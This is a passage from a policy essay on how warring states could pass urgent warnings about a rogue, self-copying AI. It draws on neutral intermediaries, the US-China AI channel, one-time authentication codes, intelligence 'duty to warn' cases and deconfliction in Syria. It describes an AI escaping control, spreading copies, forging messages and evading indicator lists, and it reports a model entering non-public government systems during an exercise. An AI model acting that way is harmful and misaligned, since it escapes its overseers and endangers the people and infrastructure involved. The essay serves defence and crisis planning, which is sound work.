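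Switzerland has represented the United States in Iran since 1980. After an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani on 3 January 2020, Washington faxed the Swiss embassy in Tehran an encrypted message asking Iran not to escalate. The Swiss ambassador delivered it by hand within hours. On 8 January Iran fired missiles at American troops in Iraq, then promptly told Washington through the Swiss that its retaliation was over.

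This is the best evidence that a neutral can carry an urgent message between enemies on the same day. But the channel had existed for four decades, both governments knew its staff, and both wanted to stop. It also connected only the leaders. A few hours after the missile attack, an Iranian air-defence crew that still expected an American response shot down a Ukrainian airliner and killed all 176 people on board. If B's leaders accepted A's warning about an AI, they would still have to pass the warning on to the people running B's cyberdefences.

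The Swiss channel can also fail during the wars it is meant for. On 20 June 2025, a week into Israel's air campaign against Iran, Switzerland temporarily closed its embassy in Tehran because of the danger to its staff. The United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites two days later. Switzerland kept its mandate, but its ambassador had left the country and could not deliver letters by hand.

### Mediators in Ukraine and the 2026 Iran war

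Gulf states have become regular intermediaries between Russia and Ukraine without being protecting powers for either. By late August 2025, the United Arab Emirates said it had mediated 17 prisoner exchanges involving 4,641 people. Qatar has helped return Ukrainian children from Russia, beginning with four in October 2023 after months of talks.

These mediators carry lists of names, which the other side can check. B could likewise check a list of infected servers, and A could hand it over a few entries at a time to see how B behaved. But an exchange can wait until both sides agree on the names, whereas a list of servers becomes outdated as the AI moves. Each side also gets its own people back in an exchange, while B might gain very little from helping A if most of the AI's copies were in A.

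The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 put more pressure on mediators. Pakistan carried a 15-point American proposal to Tehran in late March. Iran publicly rejected it within about a day and set five conditions of its own. Egypt and Turkey also passed messages. On 7 April Pakistan secured a two-week ceasefire, less than two hours before President Trump's deadline for attacking Iranian power stations and bridges.

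The mediators could therefore get a reply in a day, and probably in hours near the deadline. Agreement still took almost six weeks of war, and the two sides then disagreed about what they had accepted. Pakistan's prime minister announced that the ceasefire covered Lebanon, and Iran understood it the same way, but Israel and the United States said it did not. Israel bombed Lebanon heavily the next day. An intermediary under time pressure can get agreement by leaving a point vague, but A and B would need to agree exactly which networks to cut. Both should get the same written text, in both languages, and confirm it item by item.

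India and Pakistan arranged the ceasefire that ended their four-day conflict in May 2025 without a mediator on the call, although the United States and others had pressed them to stop. Their directors of military operations have a telephone line, which they use routinely in peacetime. At 3:35 p.m. Indian time on 10 May, the Pakistani director called his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. Each country accused the other of violations that night, but the truce then largely held. The 85 minutes between the call and the truce are a fair estimate of how fast a direct line can work once both governments have decided what to do.

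### The US–China incident channel

The AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 is a peacetime arrangement, and neither country has promised to keep it open in a war.

The two governments announced the channel in nearly identical terms, along with a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the Chinese text as saying "in November 2026". China's foreign ministry separately announced a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A war would test the military line before the AI channel, but the ministry gave few details about it.

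The proposed emergency line may be meant for runaway AI in particular, since Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) links it to risks such as out-of-control agents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

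A week later, EconoTimes found that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, and they still had not defined what counted as an incident. In June, an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. If the service had been Chinese, nobody outside the two governments could have said whether Washington should use the channel. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, a government could misread a technical event as an attack.

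玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that Chinese negotiators had run short of time in September and left the specifics for November. It called for the November talks to settle which incidents China and the United States must report, how quickly, what information they should share, and what happens if either fails to comply.

It is unclear whether that round took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks, but mentions neither the channel nor a session of the dialogue. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military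 operation should begin without human involvement. His remarks did not mention the channel either. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as due that month. By early December no public account of a separate session had appeared. The governments may count the summit itself as the exchange, or officials may have met privately.

It is also unclear which offices would be involved. China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Baptista and Chen note that the arms control department of China's foreign ministry is formally in charge of AI, while Washington has no single equivalent. A warning that reached a trade official at night would have to pass through several ministries before a military network operator saw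 it.

When the US and China discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, the US sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say the talks drifted into politics and trade as a result. They want both sides to send senior officials together with technical experts, and suggest that the two sides commit to contacting each other between meetings when something urgent happens. The Geneva channel did not survive the change of US administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

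### Would anyone answer?

The best-known reason for doubt is still China's refusal to take American calls after American forces shot down its balloon in 2023. The Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin, and his ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. China therefore refused for political reasons, and better equipment would not have changed that. Freeman also blames China's rigid hierarchy, which keeps junior officers from taking the initiative with Americans.

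Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue if the meetings are regular, keep to a narrow subject and are useful to both. Their model is the two militaries' consultations on safety at sea, which began in 1998. Regular meetings would let officials agree in advance when to send a warning and what form it should take, and get to know their counterparts. The meetings would not oblige either side to answer a call, and China has at times suspended military talks with the United States in protest at US policies.

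A stronger reply is that China had little to gain from discussing a balloon it had already lost, whereas a warning about copies on Chinese servers would help it protect itself. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in ThePrint, says both sides want to be able to manage a cross-border crisis. But Beijing would see the warning's benefit only after reading it, so the sender should put the useful part in a short written notice that the recipient can read without agreeing to talk.

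The problem Freeman raises with hierarchy needs a different remedy. B's leaders could authorise a duty officer in advance to take a few minor, reversible steps, such as disconnecting up to 100 listed civilian servers for 24 hours. The leaders would still decide on anything larger. If the warning turned out to be a trick, B would lose little, provided the officer first checked that none of the servers supported air defence, hospitals or the power grid.

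### Proving that the AI did not send the warning

A rogue AI could try to forge a warning, perhaps to make B disconnect the systems that were hunting for it. A false message that the copies were gone might be worse, because B would then reconnect its networks. Voices and video are now weak evidence of who is speaking. In June 2025 an impostor used AI to imitate US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted three foreign ministers.

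Digital signatures are the usual way to authenticate a message. The sender computes a signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. The common schemes rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, but a very capable AI trying to forge a message might find a way. A one-time authentication code avoids this risk because its security doesn't depend on such problems being hard to solve.

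Before a crisis, A and B agree on a large prime number $p$ and exchange sealed pages of random numbers. Each warning uses up one secret pair, $a$ and $b$. If the message, written as a number smaller than $p$, is $m$, A sends it with the tag

$$t = am + b \pmod p$$

meaning the remainder when $am+b$ is divided by $p$. B does the same sum and accepts the message if the tags match. With $p=101$, $a=7$, $b=30$ and $m=12$, for example, $am+b$ is 114 and the tag is 13.

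An AI that intercepts $m$ and $t$ still faces $p$ equally likely pairs $(a,b)$. For any different message, each of the $p$ possible tags fits exactly one of those pairs, so a forger has at best a $1/p$ chance of success. If $p$ is about $10^{38}$, a guess will almost certainly fail, however much intelligence or compute the AI has. A longer message needs a slightly more complex formula, and the chance of forgery rises only in proportion to the message's length. B should reject any pair it has seen before, so that the AI cannot resend an old message.

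The code fails if the AI gets the numbers, so both sides should keep them on paper and do the calculations on a simple device that has never been online. The code also proves only that somebody with A's pages sent the warning. An AI could have deceived the sender with false logs, or A could be lying, so B still has to weigh the evidence.

A warning's path matters as much as its code, because an AI that cannot forge the warning may still block or read it. Before 1963, the Soviet embassy in Washington gave its telegrams to a Western Union messenger, as Lawfare recounts, and during the Cuban missile crisis Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long letter from Moscow. The hotline that followed linked teleprinters by a dedicated cable, with a radio circuit as backup, and operators tested it every hour. A and B could use a courier or short-wave radio, which needs no internet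 connection. A radio link left unused for years may fail when it is needed, so the hourly tests are worth copying. The Institute for Security and Technology, which published the article by Kelly and colleagues, is working on a resilient crisis communications system called CATALINK.

### Choosing a route

| Route | Speed | Trust | Technical skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral state | Hours if it already represents one side; weeks to appoint a new one | Good if both sides depend on it and it has no stake in the incident | Varies; some neutrals have strong national cyber teams |
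| Red Cross | Hours to days where it has staff in both capitals | High for humanitarian matters, though either side may resent its access to the other | Low for AI incidents |
| UN body | Hours if it has a duty desk, as the IAEA does; much longer if members must vote | Depends on whether either side thinks its rival controls the agency | High in an agency's own field; no UN agency has a comparable role for AI |
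| Direct line | Minutes to transmit | Low at first, and either side can refuse to answer | Potentially the highest, if engineers staff both ends |

How much a direct line's speed matters depends on how fast the AI spreads. If its copies double once a day, a two-hour delay adds about 6% to their number and a 12-hour delay about 41%. A would do well to accept that delay to go through a neutral that B believes, since a distrustful B could easily take three days to decide how to respond to a direct message, and by then the copies would have multiplied eightfold. If they double every hour, roughly as in Air and colleagues' undefended test chain, a 12-hour delay multiplies them about 4,000 times. At that rate, only a direct line to someone with advance permission to act would be much use.

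The ICRC is a poor choice for technical messages. Hackers broke into its servers in November 2021, reached data on more than 515,000 people and went undetected for 70 days. The ICRC is useful because it has access and a reputation for confidentiality, and it could lose both if B suspected that a warning it carried was a military deception. It could more safely carry warnings about hospitals, water supplies and prison camps.

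State C hosts some of the copies, so its engineers can confirm part of A's account from their own servers. But C wants to protect its data center business and may play down what it finds. A and B would do better to let another neutral state carry the messages and treat C as a witness.

State A could send a short notice with a one-time code over the direct line and also have the neutral intermediary deliver the same text on paper. State B's duty officer could disconnect the listed servers at once, while B's leaders waited for the ambassador before doing anything they could not easily reverse.

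## Choosing what evidence to share: warnings between rival intelligence services

B's duty officer needs enough detail to act on a warning, but A's intelligence service will object to any detail that could reveal its sources. American agencies face a similar problem when they learn that terrorists are about to attack a hostile country, and they have a written rule for it.

### The duty to warn

James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, issued Intelligence Community Directive 191 in July 2015. It requires an agency with "credible and specific information" about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping to warn the intended victim or whoever protects the victim. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a "Duty to Warn" Endangered Persons* (2015) notes that foreigners count as victims and the target can be a building. American officials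 had put more emphasis on sharing threat warnings since al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998, according to VOA's *US Invoked 'Duty to Warn' Ahead of Moscow Attacks* (2024). No statute or court ruling seems to require these warnings, so the agencies apparently took on the duty voluntarily.

An agency can stay silent if the victim already knows about the threat, is a terrorist or violent criminal, or is in danger only because they are taking part in an armed conflict. It can also stay silent if a warning would "unduly endanger" American personnel, sources, methods, or intelligence or defence operations. During a war, a general could apply that last exception to almost any warning. A similar rule for rogue AI would work better if the exception let A leave out particular details but not withhold the whole warning.

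The threshold fits AI badly too. Serious injury means a substantial risk of death, or permanent disfigurement or impairment. *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks* (2015), a post on the national security blog emptywheel, raised the question of what this should mean for hacking. An AI that has only stolen compute hasn't threatened anyone with physical harm. If it later shuts down a hospital without anyone directing it to, and patients die, lawyers could argue about whether the killing is "intentional". A would then owe a warning only after the easiest time to act had passed, if it owed one at all.

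To protect its sources, an agency writes a "tearline", a version of the report that it can give to people without security clearance. (Agencies used to print this text below a line where the reader could tear the page.) The writer leaves out who or what supplied the information, the exact words of any intercepted message, and details that only one source could have known. The agency can also deliver the warning anonymously, but B would have little reason to disconnect servers over an unsigned message.

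US intelligence agencies must record the "method, means, and substance" of each warning, as an appeals court noted in *Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University v. CIA*. But the court let them refuse to say whether they had any records about a threat to Jamal Khashoggi, the journalist Saudi agents murdered in 2018. Outsiders therefore hear mainly about warnings that somebody chose to disclose, often after an attack, and cannot count how often an agency kept quiet.

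### Kerman and Crocus City Hall

On 3 January 2024, two suicide bombers killed 95 people in the Iranian city of Kerman at a ceremony for Qassem Soleimani, the general whom the United States had killed in a drone strike four years earlier. The United States had privately warned Iran a week before the bombing, according to CBS News' *Biden administration warned Iran before terror attack that killed over 80* (2024). The Wall Street Journal reported that the warning was early enough and specific enough about the location that it might have helped Iran stop the attack. Iran Times (2024) cites other reports that the warning named the anniversary and Soleimani's tomb.

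Iran may well have used the warning. Iranian officials said the bombers had found security around the tomb too tight and blown themselves up outside the cemetery. But Iran denied that the United States had alerted it. According to RFE/RL, an unnamed security source told the state news agency that "even if" the story was true, Washington had only wanted to protect itself from Iran's response. Hardliners blamed the bombing on the United States and Israel, although the Islamic State had claimed responsibility.

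Two months later the CIA's Moscow station warned Russian officials about ISIS-K, the Islamic State's Afghan branch, according to The New York Times' *Why Russia’s Vast Security Services Fell Short on Deadly Attack* (2024). American officials told The Washington Post that the warning, which Russia received on 6 March, named the Crocus City Hall concert venue as a potential target and mentioned a plan to attack a synagogue. On 7 March the US embassy publicly advised Americans in Moscow to avoid large gatherings, including concerts, for 48 hours.

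Russia seems to have taken the warning seriously at first. The FSB, its domestic security service, announced on 7 March that it had prevented an attack on a Moscow synagogue. A 15-year-old who worked in the Crocus coat check said managers had briefed staff about a possible attack and guards had carried out stricter checks, using dogs. The 48 hours passed without an attack. On 19 March President Putin called the Western warnings "outright blackmail". On 22 March gunmen killed more than 140 people at the hall, and specialised police took over an hour to arrive.

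Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, said the American information had been "too general" to identify the attackers. Both governments had reason to slant their accounts after the massacre, but the accounts are compatible, because police can know which concert hall is threatened without knowing whom to arrest. Antiwar.com's *NYT: US Didn’t Give Russia All the Information It Had About Moscow Terrorist Plot* quotes The New York Times as reporting that American officials shared only what was necessary because they feared Russia would discover their sources or methods.

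### Tips that led to arrests, and the Boston warning

Russia had openly thanked the United States for earlier tips. In December 2017 the FSB detained seven suspected Islamic State members the day before a planned suicide attack in St Petersburg, according to The Moscow Times' *CIA Helped Russian Foil Terror Plot Kremlin Thanks Trump* (2017). The Kremlin said the CIA's information had been enough to find and detain them. MPR News' *Kremlin says Putin thanked Trump for CIA tip on bombings* (2017) adds that the Kremlin promised to pass on any threats it learned of against the United States. The Day's *Putin thanks Trump for information that helped foil terrorist plot in Russia* reported that on 27 December 2019 the FSB detained two Russians it accused of planning an attack in the same city over the New Year holiday, and that it credited information from "American partners".

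Russia had also warned the United States. In March 2011 it asked the FBI to look into Tamerlan Tsarnaev, an ethnic Chechen living in the United States, describing him as a follower of radical Islam who was preparing to travel to join unspecified underground groups. David Rubincam, then the FBI's representative in Moscow, told the Associated Press (2014) that the FBI investigated and asked Russia for more information but got no response. American agencies concluded that Tsarnaev was a greater threat to Russia than to the United States. In April 2013 he and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring hundreds.

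Russia intercepted a phone call in which Tsarnaev and his mother discussed jihad, but shared it only after the Boston Marathon bombing, according to The Irish Times' *Russia ‘withheld’ intelligence on Tsarnaev, report concludes*. The conversation was vague, and Press Herald's *Report on Boston Marathon bombing finds Russia withheld information* (2014) notes that sharing it earlier might not have changed the outcome. Russia's original letter also gave two wrong dates of birth for Tsarnaev. Similar errors in a list of infected servers could send B's engineers to the wrong machines, so A would have to answer their questions after sending the list.

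### Why accurate warnings failed

The 2017 tip led the police to people they could arrest, and the arrests confirmed it. The Crocus warning gave Russia a place to guard for a short time, and it looked more like a false alarm with each day without an attack. Some American officials suspect that Russia relaxed for this reason. But relations were also much worse by 2024, so these cases can't show how much the type of information mattered.

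A Turkish warning suggests that even vague intelligence can be useful if the recipient trusts the sender. After the Crocus attack, Turkey told Russia that ISIS-K planned to strike a crowded shopping centre in Moscow, but could not say which one or when. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Turkish intelligence warned of second Moscow terror attack after Crocus City Hall* (2024) relays a Turkish newspaper's claim that the warning helped prevent this second attack. Turkey was on better terms with Moscow, which had also just learned how dangerous ISIS-K was.

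The CIA and the FSB had distrusted each other for years. Douglas London, a retired CIA officer, says in the Financial Times article *Why Russian intelligence dismissed US warnings of terror threat* that he once sent analysts to Moscow with credible information about Islamic State fighters. The Russians accused the United States of supporting the group and handed over a list of terror suspects, all of them Russian dissidents in exile. Christopher Burgess, another former CIA officer, writes for ClearanceJobs that the FSB later offered the CIA information about the Tsarnaev brothers as bait and arrested the American who came to collect it. He also describes a Russian habit of "mirror analysis", or judging a foreign warning by what Russia's own services would have intended by it.

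An individual officer has personal reasons to ignore a good warning. Andrei Soldatov, an expert on Russia's security services, told the Financial Times that Moscow had accused some officials who dealt with the Americans of treason, while American intelligence had tried to recruit others. An officer who urges his superiors to believe the CIA therefore risks his career. The war in Ukraine increased that risk and took attention away from terrorism. In the speech dismissing the warnings, Putin told the FSB that its most important job was in Ukraine.

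Accurate details in a warning can make the sender look guilty. The FSB's director, Alexander Bortnikov, alleged without evidence that Western services had helped the Crocus attackers. Social media users treated the US embassy's alert as proof of American involvement. Gyamfi Asiedu and Jacobson (2024) rated that claim false in *US warning Russia about a terror attack doesn’t mean the US ordered it*. A would find such suspicion harder to dispel, because the AI did come from A.

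The United States had little to gain from warning Russia and Iran about terrorist attacks, so both looked for a hidden motive. In an AI emergency, A would have an obvious motive, because it needs B to remove copies of the AI that A can't reach. A should say so in the warning, since B will find self-interest easier to believe than kindness. A would gain as long as B cleaned its own machines, even if B never shared intelligence in return. The case against sharing is therefore weaker here than for terrorism intelligence, where an article from the think tank CEPA argues that the United States gains nothing by sharing with Russia and cannot expect Russia to reciprocate.

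### What an AI warning would contain

A's warning should include something B can check within minutes, such as a server address and the times the AI connected to it. The table lists what A could share, from least to most revealing.

| Evidence | What B could do with it | What A would give away |
|---|---|---|
| An incident exists | Delay retaliation, call in staff and search its logs | That A has lost an AI and its cyber specialists are busy |
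| Indicators of compromise | Find and disconnect known infected machines | How far A can see into B's networks |
| Locations of compute | Cut off the data centers where copies run, or ask C to do it | A's map of B's data centers and, for sites in A, a list of possible targets |
| Fingerprints of the model | Recognise copies that are on nobody's list | A way to recognise related models in A's military operations |
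| Software flaws | Repair machines before the AI reaches them | Flaws that A's spies may be using, and that B could use against A |
| The weights | Study the AI offline and test ways to stop it | The AI itself |

Indicators become outdated quickly, even if the AI stays on the same machines. A file is usually identified by its hash, a short number computed from its contents. Changing a single character produces a completely different hash, so an AI that keeps rewriting its tools will soon have none that match the list. If A's intelligence service spends three days debating whether to release an indicator, it may be useless to B by then, but B will still learn what A was able to see.

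A model's fingerprint lasts longer because it depends on how the model behaves, such as its answers to a fixed set of odd questions or its coding habits. With such a fingerprint, Hugging Face might have been able to identify the model attacking it. But if A's army uses a related model, B could later use the fingerprint to prove that A was behind a covert operation.

Revealing a software flaw costs A less than it first seems, because the AI is already exploiting the flaw on B's machines and B may find it there. If the secret is worth $V$ to A, and B has a probability $s$ of discovering the flaw anyway before A next needs it, revealing it costs A only

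$$(1-s)V$$

With $s$ at 80%, that is a fifth of the flaw's full value. The US National Security Agency was in a similar position after it lost control of EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. It reportedly told Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry malware used the same flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers because many owners hadn't installed the patch.

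B doesn't need the model's weights to switch off servers. A could test its own copy and send B the results, which would provide most of the benefit of sharing the weights without giving B a powerful hacking system.

But A may give B the weights by accident. A machine that runs a copy of the AI has to hold the weights, so if A tells B where the copies in B are running, B can save one before deleting the rest. The order in the table therefore assumes that B can't get hold of a copy. Many infected machines may hold only the AI's tools while the model runs somewhere else, as in the Hugging Face incident, and A can list those machines fairly safely. For the others, A has to weigh the danger of B keeping one copy against the danger of letting the AI make thousands. B may also find the copies without A's help, in which case A would have gained nothing by staying silent.

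### Ways to make sharing less costly

Releasing the evidence in stages would let A see how B behaved before giving away anything valuable, but it takes time. The six items in the table have five waits between them, so if each wait lasts a day and the AI's copies double daily, there will be 32 times as many copies when A sends the last item. With two-hour waits, there would be only about a third more. Staging could also fail if the AI noticed the first removals and moved its other copies, or if B dismissed the first notice as too general.

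A neutral technical team could compare A's indicators with B's logs and tell B only which entries match, without showing B the full list or A the logs. But the team would hold both armies' secrets, which would make it a target for spies and for the AI. The team may also need safe passage. When the CIA's director visited Moscow in August 2026, Washington asked Ukraine to suspend strikes on the city until the delegation had left, according to a Ukrainian official cited in the Associated Press' *The Kremlin says the CIA director held talks in Moscow* (2026).

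Cryptography can reduce how much the team sees. Replacing each address with its hash isn't enough, because the older and still common type of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and anyone could hash them all and look up the matches. A method called private set intersection avoids this. A and B convert each address $x$ into a number $h(x)$ and raise it to a secret power, $a$ for A and $b$ for B, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime. They then swap lists, and each applies its own power to the other's numbers. Since

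$$(h(x)^a)^b = (h(x)^b)^a$$

an address on both lists ends up as the same number, and the team can spot it without learning any addresses.

B could still cheat by adding every address it was curious about to its list. The team could limit the length of the lists, but a whole country's genuine logs are also long. Like digital signatures, the method relies on a mathematical problem that a very capable AI might solve.

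Publishing the evidence to everyone at once would reduce the distrust. Security companies in neutral countries could test the evidence, and an officer in B could cite them instead of the enemy. B would also have less reason to suspect a trick if A's allies were disconnecting their own machines because of the same list. Defenders in many countries shared information this way to fight the Conficker worm in 2009.

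However, the AI could read a public list, and criminals could exploit a published flaw before owners repaired it. A public warning also forces the enemy's leaders to react in public. Putin ridiculed the American warnings in front of his security chiefs, whereas Iran, which was warned privately, could deny receiving the warning even though it may have used it to protect Soleimani's tomb. A could send B the server list privately, give B a few hours to act, and publish the software flaw once a repair was ready. A would lose little by letting B's government claim that its own engineers had found the copies.

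## Keeping countermeasures from being taken for attacks: military deconfliction

Even after A has sent B a list of infected servers, A's specialists may want to hunt for more copies themselves, and B's defenders could easily mistake the hunt for another cyberattack. American and Russian pilots had a similar problem over Syria. Russia began bombing there in September 2015 to support President Bashar al-Assad, when an American-led coalition was already bombing Islamic State. Unlike A and B, the United States and Russia were not at war with each other, but they backed opposing sides in the same war.

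### How the Syria line worked

The two defence ministries signed a memorandum on 20 October 2015. According to the Department of Defense's *Statement from Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook on Memorandum of Understanding*, it contained safety rules for aircrews, agreed radio frequencies, a telephone line on the ground and a working group to resolve problems. It did not provide for sharing intelligence or targets. DW reported that the United States agreed to Russia's request to keep the text secret. Neither government had to soften its position to sign. Cook called Russia's strategy in Syria counterproductive at the same press conference, as Ferdinando recounts in *U.S., Russia Sign Memorandum on Air Safety in Syria*.

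The line connected the coalition's air operations center in Qatar with the Russian headquarters at Hmeimim in Syria. By October 2017 the two sides were talking 15 to 20 times a day, an American general told The Washington Times (2017). Sometimes the Russians named a place they were about to bomb and asked whether the Americans had friendly forces there, although the memorandum did not require them to reveal targets.

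The American military added a second phone line, for ground forces, after a Russian threat. In 2017 a Russian general phoned at night and gave American troops 48 hours to leave their base at al-Tanf, and a young airman on duty had to interpret. The American commander asked whether the Russians wanted to talk or fight, and they chose to talk. He then set up a team in Kuwait with its own phone line, four interpreters and an officer who knew Russia well. Robert Hamilton, the first officer to hold that post, tells the story in the Stanley Center's *The Weirdest War* (2022).

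The main rule for Russian and American forces in Syria was to stay apart. Defence Secretary James Mattis told the Senate Armed Services Committee in April 2018 that their operations were "deconflicted in either time or space, mostly in space". Russian forces stayed west of the Euphrates and American forces east of it, with a few exceptions for each. The United States also had protected zones around its forces, but its air commander would not say publicly how many or where, according to Military Times' *US Russia calls increase to avoid air mishaps in Syria* (2017).

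Officers from both sides met in Jordan in autumn 2017 and drew a more detailed line down to the Iraqi border. Neither government approved it in time, but both forces generally respected it. A and B's technical staff might likewise follow a working arrangement while their leaders are still arguing about the wording. But most of the evidence comes from Hamilton, who saw only the American side.

### Deir ez-Zor, September 2016

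On 17 September 2016, American, Australian, British and Danish aircraft attacked what they took to be Islamic State fighters near the city of Deir ez-Zor. The men were almost certainly Syrian government troops. The coalition had phoned the Russians beforehand, but the caller said the strike would be nine kilometres south of the airfield instead of the city (Pawlyk 2016, *Human Error Blamed in Deadly US Strike on Syrian Troops*). The investigating officer, Richard Coe, thought it "possible" that the Russians would have objected if the caller had given the right location (The Hill, *US military blames September strike against Syrian forces on human error*).

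The coalition began bombing at 1:55 p.m. The Russians phoned to stop it, but their usual American contact was away, so they hung up. They called again and waited for him. Getting the message across took 27 minutes, and the coalition then stopped at once. Airwars' *Coalition admits four key allies killed at least 15 Syrian troops* (2016) reports 37 strikes in all, and Dawn's *Big blunders behind botched US-led strike in Syria in September* places 15 of them within those 27 minutes. Investigators could confirm 15 deaths from aerial video. Russia put the toll at 62, and a Syrian monitoring group put it at up to 90.

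Assad said the attack was deliberate, and a ceasefire that was already in trouble collapsed soon afterwards. State A would face the same suspicion if its specialists shut down the wrong servers in State B. This could well happen, because people who have settled on a target tend to ignore contrary evidence. In the Syrian case, a coalition analyst had typed that the targeted force "can't possibly be ISIL", but the message never reached the officers in charge.

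The delay happened because daily calls had given the Russians a contact they trusted, and they didn't want to tell anyone else. CENTCOM's *U.S Air Forces Central Command completes Dayr Az Zawr investigation* (2016), from the command that runs American operations in the Middle East, recommended passing critical information to whoever is available. Pellerin's *U.S. Air Forces Central Command Completes Dayr Az Zawr Investigation* reports that the command had already improved its use of the line. A and B should let any duty officer give and accept an order to stop, and the recipient should read back every location.

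### Russia's suspension, April 2017

On 7 April 2017, two American destroyers fired 59 cruise missiles at Syria's Shayrat air base in response to a chemical attack. *Russian Air Defense and the US Strike on Al-Shayrat* reports that the United States warned Russia two hours before the strike by Russian accounts, or one hour before by American accounts. Russia evacuated its people and apparently did not try to shoot down the missiles, according to VOA (2017). Syria said several soldiers and civilians died.

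Russia announced the same day that it was suspending the memorandum (The New Arab, *Russia closes communication channels with the US in Syria*, 2017). On 6 May the two countries' top generals agreed to resume it fully, according to The Express Tribune (2017). In June, after an American pilot shot down a Syrian jet, Russia suspended it again and threatened to target coalition aircraft west of the Euphrates.

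It is hard to say how much contact stopped. Mattis later called the line "never interrupted". PBS reported that General Joseph Dunford, the top American officer, said in June he was confident the two sides were still communicating. But Russia Matters' *Russia in Syria Monitor, June 13-20, 2017* (2017) quotes him as also promising to work to restore the channel within hours, and notes that the coalition moved some of its aircraft. The announcements were probably meant at least partly for the public. A and B could allow for this by agreeing that a suspension counts only if one duty officer reads it to the other, and that even then the line stays open for orders to stop.

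### The battle near Khasham, February 2018

In early February 2018, American officers watched a force of tanks and infantry gather for a week near Khasham, across the river from Deir ez-Zor. American advisers were there with the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a Kurdish-led army that the United States supported. Their post was eight kilometres east of the agreed line, according to CENTCOM (2018). The Americans reminded the Russians of the post's location by phone, and the Russians replied that they did not control the gathering force.

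The force attacked at about 10:30 p.m. on 7 February. SBS's *How a four-hour battle between Russian mercenaries and US commandos unfolded*, a reprint of a New York Times report, says that for the first 15 minutes American officers urged the Russians by phone to stop the attack. After warning shots, American aircraft bombed the attackers for three hours. According to documents the newspaper obtained, 200 to 300 of the roughly 500 attackers died, though Russian officials at first acknowledged only four dead Russian citizens. The Americans had no casualties. American officials believed that most of the attackers were Russian mercenaries, probably from the Wagner Group.

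Hamilton (2018), in *Russian and American De-Confliction Efforts in Syria*, thinks Russia probably approved the attack or at least knew of it. The head of American military intelligence, quoted by Code and Dagger, did not think Russia had directed it. Either way, Russia's denial of involvement affected what both sides did. Mattis said that once the Russian command had assured the Americans "it was not their people", he wanted the force annihilated. Russia had disowned the attackers and did not retaliate.

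The line therefore failed to prevent the battle but helped keep it from becoming a war between the United States and Russia. A and B could ask each other the same question about AI agents. If B asks whether certain agents belong to A's army and A says no, A has no grounds to complain when B destroys them. If A's army were secretly directing the agents, it would have to either admit this or lose them.

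### Fighting Islamic State without an agreement

The United States also fought alongside enemies with whom it had no such arrangement. From 2014, American forces and Iranian-backed militias both fought Islamic State in Iraq, and the Iraqi government dealt with each. When a militia-led offensive against the city of Tikrit stalled in March 2015, the government asked for American air strikes. The American commander insisted that the militias pull back first. Iraqi forces retook the city about a week after the strikes began.

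In January 2018, the United States was still bombing the Taliban heavily in Afghanistan, using 321 precision munitions that month, according to CENTCOM's *Department Of Defense Press Briefing by Lieutenant General Harrigian* (2018). Two years later, American drones were helping Taliban fighters defeat the Islamic State's Afghan branch in Kunar province. The Washington Post reported that the Americans had no direct contact with these fighters, but listened to Taliban communications to learn where the next attack would come and then bombed Islamic State there. An American general told Congress in March 2020 that the Taliban had received "very limited support".

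In both countries, the common enemy held territory that everyone could see, and each side gained from attacking it even if the other did nothing. Neither had to trust the other or admit to helping it. The Americans could also watch from the air and keep out of the way.

These truces were narrow. The United States and the Taliban signed a withdrawal agreement on 29 February 2020, and four days later American aircraft bombed Taliban fighters in another province. The lull lasted longer in Iraq. The government declared victory over Islamic State in December 2017, and serious fighting between the Americans and the militias broke out two years later, when a rocket killed an American contractor. The United States bombed the militia it blamed and then killed Soleimani in Baghdad.

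Renewed hostility can also interrupt the original task. After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, militias attacked American troops in Iraq and Syria more than 150 times, according to SOFX's *Inspector General finds that attacks on US coalition troops are significantly disrupting* (2024). Task & Purpose's *Attacks on US troops in Iraq and Syria hamstrung anti-ISIS mission* (2024) reports that these attacks held up the campaign against Islamic State. Remaining copies of an AI would benefit in the same way if A and B resumed attacking each other's networks too soon.

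### What A and B would declare

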